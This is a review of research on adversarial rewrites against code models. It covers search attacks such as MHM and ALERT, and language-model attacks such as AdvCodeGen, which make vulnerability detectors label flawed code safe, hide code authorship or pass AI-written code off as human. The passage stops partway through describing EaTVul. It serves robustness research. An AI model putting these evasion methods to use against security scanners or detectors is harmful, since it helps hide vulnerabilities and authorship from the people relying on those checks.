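# Using large language models to write adversarial program rewrites against code models

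## Adversarial rewrites and the search methods used before language models

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and classifies it, summarizes it or continues it. Developers use these models to look for security bugs, find duplicated code and write documentation. Like image classifiers, code models can change their answer when someone alters the input in a way that shouldn't matter. The simplest such change to a program is renaming a variable, which doesn't affect how the program runs.

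An adversarial rewrite is a changed program that behaves like the original but makes the code model being tested, called the target model, give a wrong answer. Researchers produce these rewrites to measure how robust a model is, and sometimes to train a more robust one. Since 2023, some researchers have used general-purpose language models to write them. Earlier attacks searched through lists of permitted changes, and newer work still compares its results against those searches.

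### Code models and what they do

A tokenizer cuts a program's text into short pieces, the code model turns each piece into a vector of learned numbers, and later layers combine the vectors. In a classification task, the model outputs a probability for each possible label, and the most probable label is the answer. Most early attacks exploit the fact that the model processes variable names in the same way as keywords and operators, and nothing forces it to treat the names as arbitrary.

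The usual targets are CodeBERT, which its developers trained on code and accompanying text to fill in hidden tokens, and GraphCodeBERT, a relative that also receives information about how values flow between variables. Researchers then fine-tune these general models, meaning that they train them further on one task. Four tasks recur:

- Vulnerability detection asks whether a function contains a security flaw. A common dataset holds 27,318 C functions from FFmpeg, a video library, and QEMU, a machine emulator.
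- Clone detection asks whether two pieces of code do the same thing.
- Authorship attribution asks which of several known programmers wrote a file.
- Code summarization asks for a sentence in plain English that describes a function.

The models are not equally accurate on these tasks even before an attack. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned CodeBERT for the first three and reported accuracies of 63.76% on vulnerability detection, 96.97% on clone detection and 90.35% on authorship attribution. The vulnerability detector therefore already gets more than a third of its yes-or-no answers wrong.

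### The definition, and how researchers keep score

The standard definition comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*. Let x be a program with correct label y, let M be the target model, and write M(x)[y] for the probability that M gives to y. Suppose M answers x correctly. Then x′ is an adversarial rewrite of x if:

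1. x′ is a legal program in its language;
2. for every legal input i, running x′ on i gives the same output as running x on i;
3. the most probable label in M(x′) is not y.

Researchers call a change that meets the second condition semantics-preserving. Nobody can run a program on every input, so the classical methods allow only kinds of changes that guarantee equivalence by construction. For this reason, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, only renamed variables and added unused code. They pointed out that reordering statements would require a deeper analysis of the program to ensure that its behavior stayed the same.

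Summarization needs a different third condition, because many sentences can describe one function correctly. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) counted an attack as a success when the new summary scored zero on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a text shares with a reference text.

The main measure of an attack is its attack success rate, or ASR:

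ASR = (programs in X for which the attack finds an adversarial rewrite) / (all programs in X)

Here X normally contains only programs that the target model classified correctly before the attack. Yang and colleagues also require each program to have at least one local variable, since a renaming attack needs something to rename. The other common measure is the number of queries, or calls to the target model, made during the search. Queries take up most of the running time, and a service hosting the model may charge for them or limit how quickly they can be sent.

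The search methods available to an attacker depend on how much access they have to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals, or those of a similar model. Yefet and colleagues used gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would move the output, to choose new names and unused declarations. They changed correct predictions to any wrong one up to 94% of the time, and to a wrong one they had chosen up to 89% of the time. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs. Score-based access returns the probabilities, while label-only access returns just the answer. *AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows for label-only access in a later attack that uses a language model. Without probabilities, a black-box attacker cannot tell which failed attempts came close to changing the answer.

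### One function, four ways to change it

This short C function counts how many numbers in an array are larger than a limit:

```c
int count_above(int *values, int n, int limit)
{
    int count = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (values[i] > limit)
            count++;
    }
    return count;
}
```

Identifier substitution renames variables or functions consistently and leaves everything else alone:

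```c
int count_above(int *scores, int n, int cutoff)
{
    int hits = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (scores[i] > cutoff)
            hits++;
    }
    return hits;
}
```

A structural rewrite keeps the names and changes the form of statements, loops or branches. Here a `while` loop replaces the `for` loop:

```c
int count_above(int *values, int n, int limit)
{
    int count = 0;
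    int i = 0;
    while (i < n) {
        if (values[i] > limit)
            count += 1;
        i++;
    }
    return count;
}
```

Dead code is code that never runs or has no effect on the result. The variable `width` below does nothing, and the condition on the line after it is never true:

```c
int count_above(int *values, int n, int limit)
{
    int count = 0;
    int width = 8;
    if (n != n)
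        count = width;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (values[i] > limit)
            count++;
    }
    return count;
}
```

A programmer asked simply to write the function another way might produce something like this:

```c
int count_above(int *values, int n, int limit)
{
    int total = 0;
    for (; n > 0; n--)
        total += (*values++ > limit);
    return total;
}
```

This version walks through the array with a pointer, counts down instead of up, and adds the result of the comparison (1 or 0 in C) directly to the total. It takes some thought to see that it returns the same number as the original, while the renamed version is obviously equivalent. Most early research stayed with renaming, where it is easiest to check that the program's behavior is unchanged, and focused on how to choose the names.

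### Sampling names at random: MHM

Zhang and colleagues treated the choice as a sampling problem. Their method, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier or MHM, borrows a standard statistical technique for wandering through a very large space while spending more time in the interesting parts. The interesting parts here are the programs on which the target model doubts the correct label. Each round has three steps:

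1. Pick at random one of the identifiers that the program itself defines.
2. Pick at random a new name from a vocabulary, leaving out names already in use.
3. Rename, query the target model, and decide whether to keep the change.

The third step follows an acceptance rule. If x is the current program and x′ the renamed one, MHM keeps x′ with probability

min{ 1, (1 − M(x′)[y]) / (1 − M(x)[y]) }

The quantity 1 − M(x)[y] is the probability that the model gives to all the wrong labels together. Suppose the model puts 0.90 on the correct label of `count_above`, and that renaming `limit` to `cutoff` lowers this to 0.80. The ratio is 0.20/0.10, or 2, so MHM certainly keeps the new name. If the renaming had instead raised the model's confidence to 0.95, the ratio would be 0.05/0.10, and MHM would keep the change half the time. Accepting some bad moves is deliberate, since a search that only ever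 takes improvements can get stuck at a point from which no single renaming helps. (The full Metropolis-Hastings formula also weighs how likely the search is to propose each move and its reverse. MHM draws names uniformly, so these terms roughly cancel and the authors drop them.)

MHM was tested on a dataset of C and C++ solutions to 104 programming problems, where the model has to recognize which problem a program solves. For each model, MHM started from 1,000 programs that the model had classified correctly. It succeeded on 71.3% of them against an LSTM, an older type of network that takes code as a sequence of tokens, and on 92.1% against ASTNN, which uses the program's syntax tree. ASTNN was more accurate on ordinary programs, at 98.2% compared with 92.9% for the LSTM, but its higher accuracy did not make it more resistant to MHM.

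Every rewrite compiled and produced the same results as the original program on the test cases. A genetic attack designed for English text changed the LSTM's answer 92.5% of the time, but only 11.1% of those programs were valid, so its real success rate was 10.3%.

In one program about prime numbers, MHM renamed the variable `sushu`, romanized Chinese for "prime number", to `maxindex`, and the model then misclassified the program. The original name was correlated with the correct label in the training data, and the model had apparently relied on it. Retraining with 2,000 adversarial rewrites added to the training set reduced MHM's success rate against ASTNN from 92.1% to 54.7%, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

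### Ranking the variables first: ALERT

MHM picks variables at random, which wastes queries, and it may give them absurd names. Yang and colleagues show a three-line function in which MHM renames `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Their method, ALERT, renames the same variable to `queue`.

ALERT gets replacement variable names from a pre-trained code model. It hides each occurrence of a variable and has the model predict 60 candidates for it, then keeps the 30 whose vectors are closest to the original name's. It then searches these candidates, and runs a second search only if the first fails.

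The first is greedy. ALERT works out how much each variable contributes to the correct answer by blanking its occurrences one at a time and recording the loss of confidence:

importance of occurrence i = M(x)[y] − M(x with occurrence i blanked)[y]

A variable's importance is the sum of its importance at each occurrence. In `count_above` the index `i` occurs four times, `count` three times and each of the other variables twice, so a name that matters only slightly at any one spot can still rank first. ALERT takes the most important variable and tries all its candidate names. If one of them changes the target model's answer, the attack ends. Otherwise ALERT keeps the name that lowered the model's confidence most and moves to the next variable.

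Greedy search is fast but doesn't revisit earlier choices, and the best new name for `count` may be a poor one once `limit` has also been renamed. So when the greedy pass fails, ALERT runs a genetic search, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and recombines them. Each member (a "chromosome") is a full list of renamings, and its fitness is the drop in confidence it causes, M(x)[y] − M(x′)[y]. The starting population is built from the greedy pass's results and has one member for each variable, with only that variable renamed.

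Each round then produces 64 children. With probability 0.7, a child comes from crossover, which takes the first part of one list and the rest of another. For example, crossing a member that renames only `count` to `hits` with one that renames only `limit` to `cutoff` can produce a child with both changes. The other children come from mutation, which gives one variable a different candidate name. The fittest survive into the next round.

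The genetic stage can use many more queries than the greedy pass. `count_above` has five variables, so the greedy pass needs 13 queries to rank them and at most 150 to try out names. The number of genetic rounds is five times the number of variables, with a minimum of ten. For this function that allows 25 rounds of 64 children, or up to 1,600 further queries.

Yang and colleagues compared ALERT with MHM on CodeBERT, and got these success rates:

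| Task | MHM, using ALERT's names | ALERT, greedy stage only | ALERT, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 35.66% | 49.42% | 53.62% |
| Clone detection | 20.05% | 23.20% | 27.79% |
| Authorship attribution | 19.27% | 30.28% | 35.78% |

ALERT also used 49.62% fewer queries than MHM, and its greedy stage alone used 82.57% fewer. Most of the gain in success therefore comes from the greedy stage. The authorship test set has only 132 files, so a single file changes the result in that row by most of a percentage point.

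The second column shows results for a modified version of MHM that chooses only from ALERT's own list of plausible names. The reason given for this restriction is that an adversarial rewrite should look natural to a programmer, and four programmers who rated examples did find the original MHM's names unnatural. The restriction makes the comparison of the two search procedures fair, but the results don't show how ALERT compares with MHM when MHM can use any name.

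### Four later searches

CARROT, from 2022, is one of several other methods that newer papers use as baselines. It combines renaming with dead code. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) describes it as a hill-climbing search, which repeatedly takes the best next step, guided by gradients and changes in the model's predictions.

CODA narrows the search by using other programs as guides. It finds programs in the training data that resemble the input but have the label the target model considers second most likely for it. It then rewrites the input to be more like them, first by applying 20 structural rules and then by borrowing their variable names. In the paper's example, a sorting function is rewritten with the `while` loops and two of the names from a palindrome checker, and CodeBERT then labels it a palindrome checker with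 90.88% confidence.

BeamAttack, by Du and colleagues, sorts variables by the kind of statement they appear in and starts with the kinds that had proved most fragile, such as `for` and `if` statements. Its beam search keeps the best two to five versions of the program at each step, while a greedy search keeps only one. BeamAttack had a higher success rate than ALERT in all 18 combinations of model and dataset tested, with about 12% fewer queries on average.

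*Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* (Huang, Sun and Yan, 2025) presents ITGen, which encodes each version of a program as a string of bits and learns from failed attempts using Bayesian optimization, a statistical method for predicting which untried option is most promising. Huang, Sun and Yan report average success rates that are, in relative terms, 47.98% higher than ALERT's and 69.70% higher than BeamAttack's. The larger gain over BeamAttack suggests that BeamAttack did worse than ALERT in their runs, though BeamAttack's own authors found the opposite.

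### The 2023 comparison

Disagreements of this kind are hard to settle when each paper tests its own method in its own way. Du and colleagues ran five attacks under common conditions against three models (CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART) on clone detection, vulnerability detection and summarization, with more than 100 million queries in all. Besides MHM and ALERT they included three others. ACCENT picks names whose vectors are close to the original's. WIR-Random ranks variables by importance, much as ALERT does, but then tries random names. StyleTransfer leaves names alone and applies eight stock changes, such as swapping loop types, reordering independent statements and adding dead code, to make up to 500 versions of each program. The averages over all models and tasks were:

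| Attack | Success rate | Target-model queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 57.83% | 1,614 | 4.39 |
| WIR-Random | 38.77% | 213 | 0.52 |
| ACCENT | 36.40% | 160 | 2.75 |
| ALERT | 20.32% | 1,946 | 4.31 |
| StyleTransfer | 12.12% | 446 | 14.72 |

None of the five methods did well on success, speed and naturalness together. MHM had the most successes but needed many queries, and its rewrites were among the least similar to the original code. WIR-Random was fast and fairly successful, but it also chose odd names. ALERT stayed closest to the original on three of the four similarity measures, but this lowered its success rate and increased the number of queries it needed. The authors conclude that a higher success rate generally requires more queries. ALERT fits that pattern poorly, since it used the most queries and ranked fourth in success.

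MHM beat ALERT this time, reversing the earlier result, but it could now use any name in its vocabulary. On clone detection with CodeBERT, where both papers used the same dataset, MHM succeeded 20.05% of the time with ALERT's names and 47.13% of the time with names from its own vocabulary. The list of names seems to matter at least as much as the search method. Du and colleagues suspect that strange names work partly because they are unlike anything in the model's training data. If so, some of MHM's successes are weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary code. ALERT's success rate on the same dataset also fell, from 27.79% in its own paper to 14.48% here, even with settings taken from the original, so differences of that size between papers can evidently come from the set-up alone.

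Success rates also varied widely by task. The five attacks together succeeded 52.25% of the time on summarization, 24.39% on clone detection and 22.62% on vulnerability detection. Summaries depend heavily on a few names. MHM succeeded against 61.32% of CodeBERT's summaries by replacing only one name, either the function's or a parameter's. On clone detection, StyleTransfer succeeded less than 1% of the time against each of the three models. The authors guess that clone detectors are trained on so many restructured copies that they learn to ignore the restructuring. On vulnerability detection, StyleTransfer's eight changes succeeded against CodeBERT 21.97% of the time, more often than either ALERT or WIR-Random.

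### A fixed menu of changes

All of these methods choose from a set of options prepared in advance. Tian and colleagues note that the number of valid variable names is almost infinite, so each method has to narrow them to a set it can search. ALERT considers 60 names for a variable, and MHM draws 1,500 from a fixed dictionary. *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) argues that these sets are too small and uniform, which limits the success rate. Adding more names does not easily solve the problem, because the attack normally has to query the target model to test each one.

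The lists of structural changes are even shorter, with eight changes in StyleTransfer and 20 rules in CODA. To add a change, someone has to work out when it is safe and then write a program to make it. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues listed swapping `for` and `while` loops as future work. Jung and colleagues' main complaint about the earlier attacks is that their predefined rules produce changes with little of the variety of real code. For example, neither StyleTransfer nor CODA includes the change in the last version of `count_above`, which turns an indexed loop with an `if` inside it into one that counts a pointer down and adds up comparisons, though a C programmer could write it quickly. By the end of 2023 Du and colleagues were suggesting that future attacks use ChatGPT, but only to pick more natural names.

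## Prompting a model to rewrite a whole function

Researchers can give a language model `count_above` and ask for another function that does the same thing, without listing the permitted changes. A language model used this way is called the attacker model. The simplest attack makes one such request, then calls the target model once to see whether its answer has changed.

Programmers also ask models to rewrite whole functions for ordinary reasons. *LLM-Assisted Code Cleaning For Training Accurate Code Generators* (2023) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to give variables clearer names and split long programs into smaller functions. The researchers ran each program's test cases on the rewrite and tried again up to five times if it failed. An attack can use almost the same prompt, then call the target model on the rewrite.

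### What the prompt can specify

In free rewriting, the attacker model selects what to change. The simplest prompt requests another version of the function without giving a reason or mentioning a detector, so any change in the detector's output is a side effect of paraphrasing.

A free-rewriting prompt can also state the goal, such as stopping a vulnerability detector from flagging the code. The attacker model still chooses the changes, but it can use whatever it has learned about how detectors make mistakes.

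In rule-guided rewriting, the prompt specifies the change. For `count_above`, the change might be turning the `for` loop into a `while` loop. The model has less freedom, but researchers can compare different kinds of change and check whether the model made the one they asked for. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) uses a prompt of this kind, with a fixed instruction to make the code less readable while keeping it working and a blank slot for instructions on a particular change.

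### How AdvCodeGen works

AdvCodeGen, the system that Jung and colleagues built to test vulnerability detectors, uses rule-guided prompts. It starts from a C or C++ function with a known flaw, and it succeeds if the detector labels the rewritten function safe. The attacker model is GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI. There are 19 rules in four groups:

| Group | Rules | Examples |
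|---|---|---|
| Control statements | 6 | Turn an `if` into a `switch`, or a `for` loop into a `while` loop; remove a `goto` |
| Code depth | 4 | Put an extra `if` that is always true inside an existing one |
| Identifiers and types | 4 | Rename a variable; store a result in a temporary variable first |
| Operators | 5 | Add redundant brackets; split a long condition into parts |

An attack goes as follows:

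1. A parser called Tree-sitter turns the function into a syntax tree, which shows how its statements and expressions fit together. AdvCodeGen uses the tree to find out which rules apply. `count_above` has a loop, an `if` and several names to work on, but no `goto` to remove.
2. For each block of code it has found, AdvCodeGen picks one of the applicable rules at random.
3. It fills in a prompt template with three parts. The first gives GPT-4o-mini the role of an expert in transforming C and C++ code, the second requires that all unit tests still pass, and the third names the rule and gives an example.
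4. Tree-sitter parses the reply. If it finds a syntax error, AdvCodeGen discards the rewrite or asks for another.
5. The detector classifies the rewrite. If it still flags the function, AdvCodeGen tries other rules or prompts until it reaches a retry limit.

The changes build up over four successive steps. By then the median function differs from the original by about 38 tokens, which is close to what 40 steps of an older token-by-token attack produce. After two steps, `count_above` might look like this:

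```c
int count_above(int *values, int n, int limit)
{
    int count = 0;
    int i = 0;
    while (i < n) {
        if (values[i] > limit) {
            if (1) {
                count++;
            }
        }
        i++;
    }
    return count;
}
```

AdvCodeGen does very little searching. It uses the detector's answer only to decide whether to stop.

The requirement about unit tests is only an instruction to GPT-4o-mini, because the functions in the two datasets have no tests. The syntax check can't detect changes in behavior, and at least one published example contains such a change. It adds an empty `case 0` above `case 1` in a `switch`, so the code under `case 1` now also runs when the value is 0. On a separate set of problems with tests, about 97% of rewrites compiled and 92% passed.

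### Does it help to state the aim?

Jung and colleagues compared the three kinds of prompt on six detectors. Four were fine-tuned versions of CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, and the other two came from larger code-writing models, StarCoder2 and CodeGen2.5. They trained each detector once on BigVul, a collection of functions linked to publicly recorded vulnerabilities, and once on Devign, which includes functions from FFmpeg and QEMU. After removing near-duplicates and very long functions, they had 862 vulnerable functions left for testing.

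Free rewriting succeeded about 34% of the time with no stated aim and 30% with the aim stated. Rule-guided rewriting succeeded 51% of the time, well above the four classical attacks in the same paper. Averaging the results for the six detectors on each dataset gives:

| Prompt | BigVul | Devign |
|---|---|---|
| Free rewriting, no stated aim | 44.3% | 22.4% |
| Free rewriting, aim stated | 36.8% | 23.6% |
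| Rule-guided rewriting | 62.3% | 40.0% |

On BigVul, stating the aim in the prompt lowered the success rate against every detector by 2 to 10 percentage points. On Devign, it made little difference, except for a 7-point gain against StarCoder2. These results don't show that stating the aim helps in general, and only the BigVul results suggest that it hurts.

A likely reason is that the prompt gave GPT-4o-mini a goal but no information about the detector, so the model would have had to guess which features of the code the detector relies on. As the paper describes the prompts, the one that stated the goal also asked for "functionally equivalent" code, while the other asked only for transformed versions, which may have allowed larger changes. The comparison also used only one small model and one version of each prompt, and a stronger model might make better use of the stated goal.

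The result for free rewriting, with no aim of fooling the detectors, is more worrying for anyone who relies on them. On BigVul, it changed the answers of five of the six detectors between 48% and 56% of the time, and those of the sixth, GraphCodeBERT, 13% of the time. A developer who asked an AI assistant to tidy up a vulnerable function could get much the same effect by accident. Some of the changed answers may be correct, however, since a model that rewrites a function freely can remove the flaw without being asked to, and ordinary unit tests often wouldn't reveal this.

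Adding the rules raised the success rate of free rewriting by about 17 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from extra attempts, because Jung and colleagues describe retries for AdvCodeGen but not for the other two prompts. They also wrote an ordinary program that applies the same 19 rules, and found that GPT-4o-mini's rewrites varied more in line and token counts. But they don't report how often the program's rewrites fooled a detector, so it is unclear how much the language model contributes to the attack's success.

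### Which rules worked

In another test, GPT-4o-mini applied each rule once, on its own, to the functions where it was possible. These are the averages over the six detectors, calculated from the results for individual rules:

| Group | BigVul | Devign |
|---|---|---|
| Control statements | 67% | 20% |
| Code depth | 55% | 30% |
| Identifiers and types | 54% | 16% |
| Operators | 40% | 9% |

(The paper's text gives higher averages for BigVul, such as 79.59% for control statements, but those are for CodeT5 alone.)

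The most successful rule on BigVul was removing a `goto`, which worked every time against three detectors. But its success rates were all 100%, 87.5% or 33.33%, which suggests that it was tried on only a few functions. Splitting a condition into parts is probably a better example of a strong rule, since it succeeded between 73% and 82% of the time against every detector except GraphCodeBERT.

Even adding redundant brackets worked about half the time on BigVul, again with GraphCodeBERT as the exception. Brackets seem unlikely to matter so much to a vulnerability detector. GPT-4o-mini may have changed other things as it copied out the function, such as spacing or comments, and the detectors may have reacted to those changes. The renaming results also suggest this. A single renaming by GPT-4o-mini changed CodeT5's answer between 41% and 57% of the time, while ALERT, which searches for the most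 damaging names, managed less than 3%. Having GPT-4o-mini copy out each function unchanged would be a useful control, but the paper doesn't include one.

GraphCodeBERT's resistance on BigVul may also be weaker than it looks. Jung and colleagues attribute this resistance to the model's extra information about data flow, but GraphCodeBERT detected only 40% of the vulnerable functions before the attack, compared with 64% to 97% for the other detectors. The attack may therefore have been left with the functions that were easiest to recognize as vulnerable. On Devign, where GraphCodeBERT detected 83%, the full attack succeeded against it 36% of the time, more often than against CodeBERT or UniXcoder.

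The lower success rates on Devign don't show that those detectors are robust. Their accuracy was only 53% to 64% on a yes-or-no question, and StarCoder2 found just 15% of the vulnerable functions. The authors mention poor underlying performance as one possible reason for the difference from BigVul. A detector that has learned little from the code has less accuracy to lose when someone rewrites that code. On BigVul, every detector was more than 97% accurate on the original code but stopped performing well after small edits, which suggests that the detectors had learned surface patterns that happen to go with vulnerable functions in that dataset.

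### Training detectors on the rewrites

Jung and colleagues also tried adversarial training, or retraining on rewrites, with three of the BigVul detectors. They collected about 430 successful rewrites for each one, added 90% of them to the original training data, and kept the rest for testing. Accuracy on the test rewrites rose sharply:

| Detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 37.21% | 97.73% |
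| CodeT5 | 30.23% | 81.40% |
| UniXcoder | 34.09% | 86.36% |

The detectors also did as well as before on the original functions.

The training and test rewrites both came from GPT-4o-mini using the same 19 rules, so the experiment doesn't show how the detectors would handle another attacker model or a change outside those rules. The test was also easier than the one Zhang and colleagues used in 2020, when they reran their attack from the start against their retrained models. Here the retrained detectors only had to classify rewrites that AdvCodeGen had already made, about 43 for each detector. The starting accuracy on these rewrites is also odd, because it should have been zero if they had all fooled the detector.

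Every rewrite added to the training data came from a vulnerable function and kept the label "vulnerable", so a detector could do well on the test by learning that code in GPT-4o-mini's style is vulnerable. That style seems recognizable, since a separate classifier in the same paper distinguished rewrites from original code with 82% to 84% accuracy. Ruling out this shortcut would require rewriting safe functions in the same way and checking that the retrained detectors still classified them as safe.

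### Hiding who wrote a program

Authorship attribution depends on style, so changing a program's style should easily defeat it. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) had already done this with a classical search method, Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of changes and spends more time on the promising ones. On code by 204 programmers, the search cut the accuracy of two attribution methods from over 88% to 1%.

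Few studies have tested language models directly on this task, and their results are weaker. Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to restyle ten samples of Java code. The target was a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer. It used 109 measurements of wording, layout and syntax, and was 95% accurate on ordinary code. Its labels were code repositories, so strictly speaking it recognized projects rather than people.

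They tried four kinds of request: change the style, imitate a well-known programmer or regional convention, match an example, or translate the code into C++ and back. They tried each as a single prompt and as a series of steps. For a plain change of style, the steps were to work out what the code does, list other ways of doing it, and rewrite the code using one of them.

In the paper's table of individual outcomes, 13 of the 80 single-prompt rewrites escaped recognition, compared with 27 of the 80 written in steps. (The averages in the paper's text are a little lower.) The difference was greatest for the plain request to change the style, which worked in 1 of 20 attempts as a single prompt and 9 of 20 as a series of steps. Translation into C++ and back worked most often overall, in 13 of 40 attempts. With only ten samples, the ranking of the methods could easily change in a larger test.

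Many of the rewrites didn't work as programs. Pordanesh and Tan were able to put 80 of them back into their original projects and run the tests. Of these, 46 compiled and passed, and only eight of the 46 also escaped recognition. Most of the other 34 failed to compile, often because the model had changed a class name, function name or data type. A function in a larger project has to keep the names that other files use, and a prompt containing only one piece of code doesn't identify those names.

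Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) ran a much larger experiment with rule-guided prompts in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*. They took 4,072 solutions from LeetCode, a website that sets programming problems and checks the answers, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one with 28 different prompts. LeetCode accepted 41.85% of the resulting 114,016 rewrites as correct.

A parser then checked whether the rule applied to the original code, whether GPT-4o had followed it, and whether anything else had changed. About a quarter of the accepted rewrites failed this check, leaving 35,498, so GPT-4o often departed from the prompt even when the program still worked. AdvCodeGen has no such check, which is another reason to be careful with its results for individual rules.

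The remaining rewrites fooled six of the seven language models used for attribution between 16% and 29% of the time. The seventh, Code Llama, was wrong on 57%, but the researchers had been able to fine-tune only a small part of it. An older neural network was wrong on 42%. Changes that affected more lines tended to work better, such as removing comments, altering functions or adding print statements. (Extra print statements change a program's output, so they don't meet the strict definition of an equivalent program, even if LeetCode accepts the result.)

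On renaming, GPT-4o had an average success rate of 21% across five models, compared with 72% for ALERT. ALERT had the target's confidence scores and the pre-trained model that the target was built on, while GPT-4o made one attempt with no feedback. The comparison therefore mostly measures the value of feedback and is weak evidence of which attacker writes better code. Dipongkor and colleagues argue that GPT-4o's setup is more realistic because an attacker usually can't see inside the target, and they may be right.

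Language models can also do the attribution. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, found that language models could often tell whether two programs had the same author and held up fairly well against older attacks on attribution. Those attacks didn't use a language model to restyle the code, so the experiment doesn't show how well one language model would perform on another's rewrites. For ordinary prose, according to the review of earlier work in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), simple prompts often fail to fool authorship checks, while more strategic attacks have hidden the author up to 92% of the time.

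### Passing AI-written code off as human

Detectors of AI-written code classify programs as written by a person or by a language model. Using a language model to evade them has a drawback, since the rewritten program is also AI-written.

*Uncovering LLM-Generated Code* (Ye, Du and colleagues, 2025) used this to detect AI-written code. A language model explained a program and then rewrote it, and the method measured how similar the two versions were. The rewrite tended to stay closer to the original when the original was AI-written. Given one program by a model and one by a person, and using eight rewrites of each by GPT-3.5, the method picked out the AI-written one about 81% of the time on one set of Python problems, compared with 67% for the best older method. If free rewriting pulls human code towards a model's usual style, that might also help explain why untargeted paraphrasing disrupted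 so many of the BigVul detectors.

These habits are easy to measure. Park, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of LLM-Paraphrased Code and Identification of the Responsible LLM*, had four language models paraphrase 4,271 human-written files from before such models were widely used. In all four programming languages, the clearest difference between the originals and the paraphrases was the proportion of comment lines. A small neural network given ten measurements of style detected whether an AI-written file was a paraphrase of a particular human-written one, with F1 scores of 88% to 93%. F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. The researchers had first removed the quarter of paraphrases most similar to their originals, which may have been the hardest to tell apart by style.

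Asking a model to write like a human seems to make its code harder to detect. *Droid* (Orel, Paul et al., 2025) tested detectors on a set of programs, about half of which came from prompts of this kind and the rest from models given extra training to prefer human-written answers. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 10% of these programs. Two other detectors, M4 and CoDet-M4, caught 73% and 63%, but they also labeled most human-written code as AI-written. The paper's own detector caught 92% after training on similar examples, and it still correctly identified at least 93% of human-written code.

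It isn't clear how much of this was due to the prompts. The published results combine the two halves of the test set, and GPTZero classified code poorly even when nobody had tried to disguise it. The experiment also differs from an adversarial rewrite because the models wrote new programs from a task description and had no original program whose behavior they had to preserve.

Detectors do better on paraphrased code. According to *AICD Bench* (2026), detectors fine-tuned for an earlier benchmark, CodeMirage, had F1 scores above 80% on paraphrased programs. But very small edits can fool a detector. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples, one that changes a `for` loop to a `while` loop and one that renames a variable from `j` to `n`. In both cases the detector went from 99.99% confidence that the code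 was AI-written to at least 99.9% confidence that it was human-written. The paper's automated attack uses a genetic search over names and structures and doesn't ask a language model to restyle the code.

The detectors' accuracy on unaltered code also limits what such tests can show. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) describes an experiment with five detectors and 13 variants of a ChatGPT prompt. The detectors couldn't reliably separate AI-written from human-written code. According to *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (2026), researchers usually test detectors on code from a fixed set of existing models, so the detectors' accuracy on code from newer models is unclear. If a detector misses a restyled program from a new model, it might have missed the unaltered version too.

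## Prompting a model to write misleading code for insertion

A rewrite can also keep every original line and add new ones. The attacker model writes inert code, such as dead code or print statements, to insert into the function. If the model writes only the new lines, it can't accidentally damage the original ones, as GPT-4o-mini did when it added a `case` to a `switch`. The new lines can still cause problems, for example by reusing a variable name or printing something the original program didn't.

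### Why the meaning of the added lines matters

The `width` lines added to `count_above` earlier are padding. They do nothing, and they suggest nothing about what the function is for. A print statement can be more misleading:

```c
int count_above(int *values, int n, int limit)
{
    int count = 0;
    printf("Sorting the array\n");
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (values[i] > limit)
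            count++;
    }
    return count;
}
```

The function still returns the same number, but it now contains a plain English message that points a model summarizing it to the wrong answer. Added lines can also mislead a trained classifier. If certain words are more common in functions labeled safe, adding code that contains them may raise the probability of "safe", even if that code does nothing. Random padding would have either effect only by chance.

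In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 general-purpose models on predicting the output of Python programs. When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, dead code such as unused declarations lowered their accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average. Misleading comments drafted by GPT-4o lowered it by 13.5 points, and misleading print statements by 13.3. The comparison is rough because the insertions differed in length and position as well as in meaning. The gap also varied by model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about 6 points whether the insertions were dead code or misleading comments.

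Misleading comments did much less harm in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026). Thornton wrote 100 code samples with one vulnerability each and asked eight models to review them, with and without comments claiming that the code was safe. The comments changed detection rates by −5 to +4 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. Some of the models were much newer than those in *CodeCrash*, but Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were in both studies, and misleading comments had lowered their scores by 8 to 9 points in *CodeCrash*. The difference in task may therefore matter more than the age of the models. A sample of 100 is too small to rule out a drop of a few points, and Thornton used fixed comments, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who revises them after seeing the model's answers.

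### EaTVul: building snippets from influential words

EaTVul is an attack on vulnerability detectors that Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *EaTVul*, presented at the USENIX Security conference. It tries to make a detector label a vulnerable function as safe by adding short pieces of code, or snippets. ChatGPT writes the snippets, but other methods decide which words they should contain and which snippets to use. The attack has six stages:

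1. The attacker trains a substitute detector, called a surrogate, on public vulnerability data. It has an attention layer, which gives each token in a function a weight.
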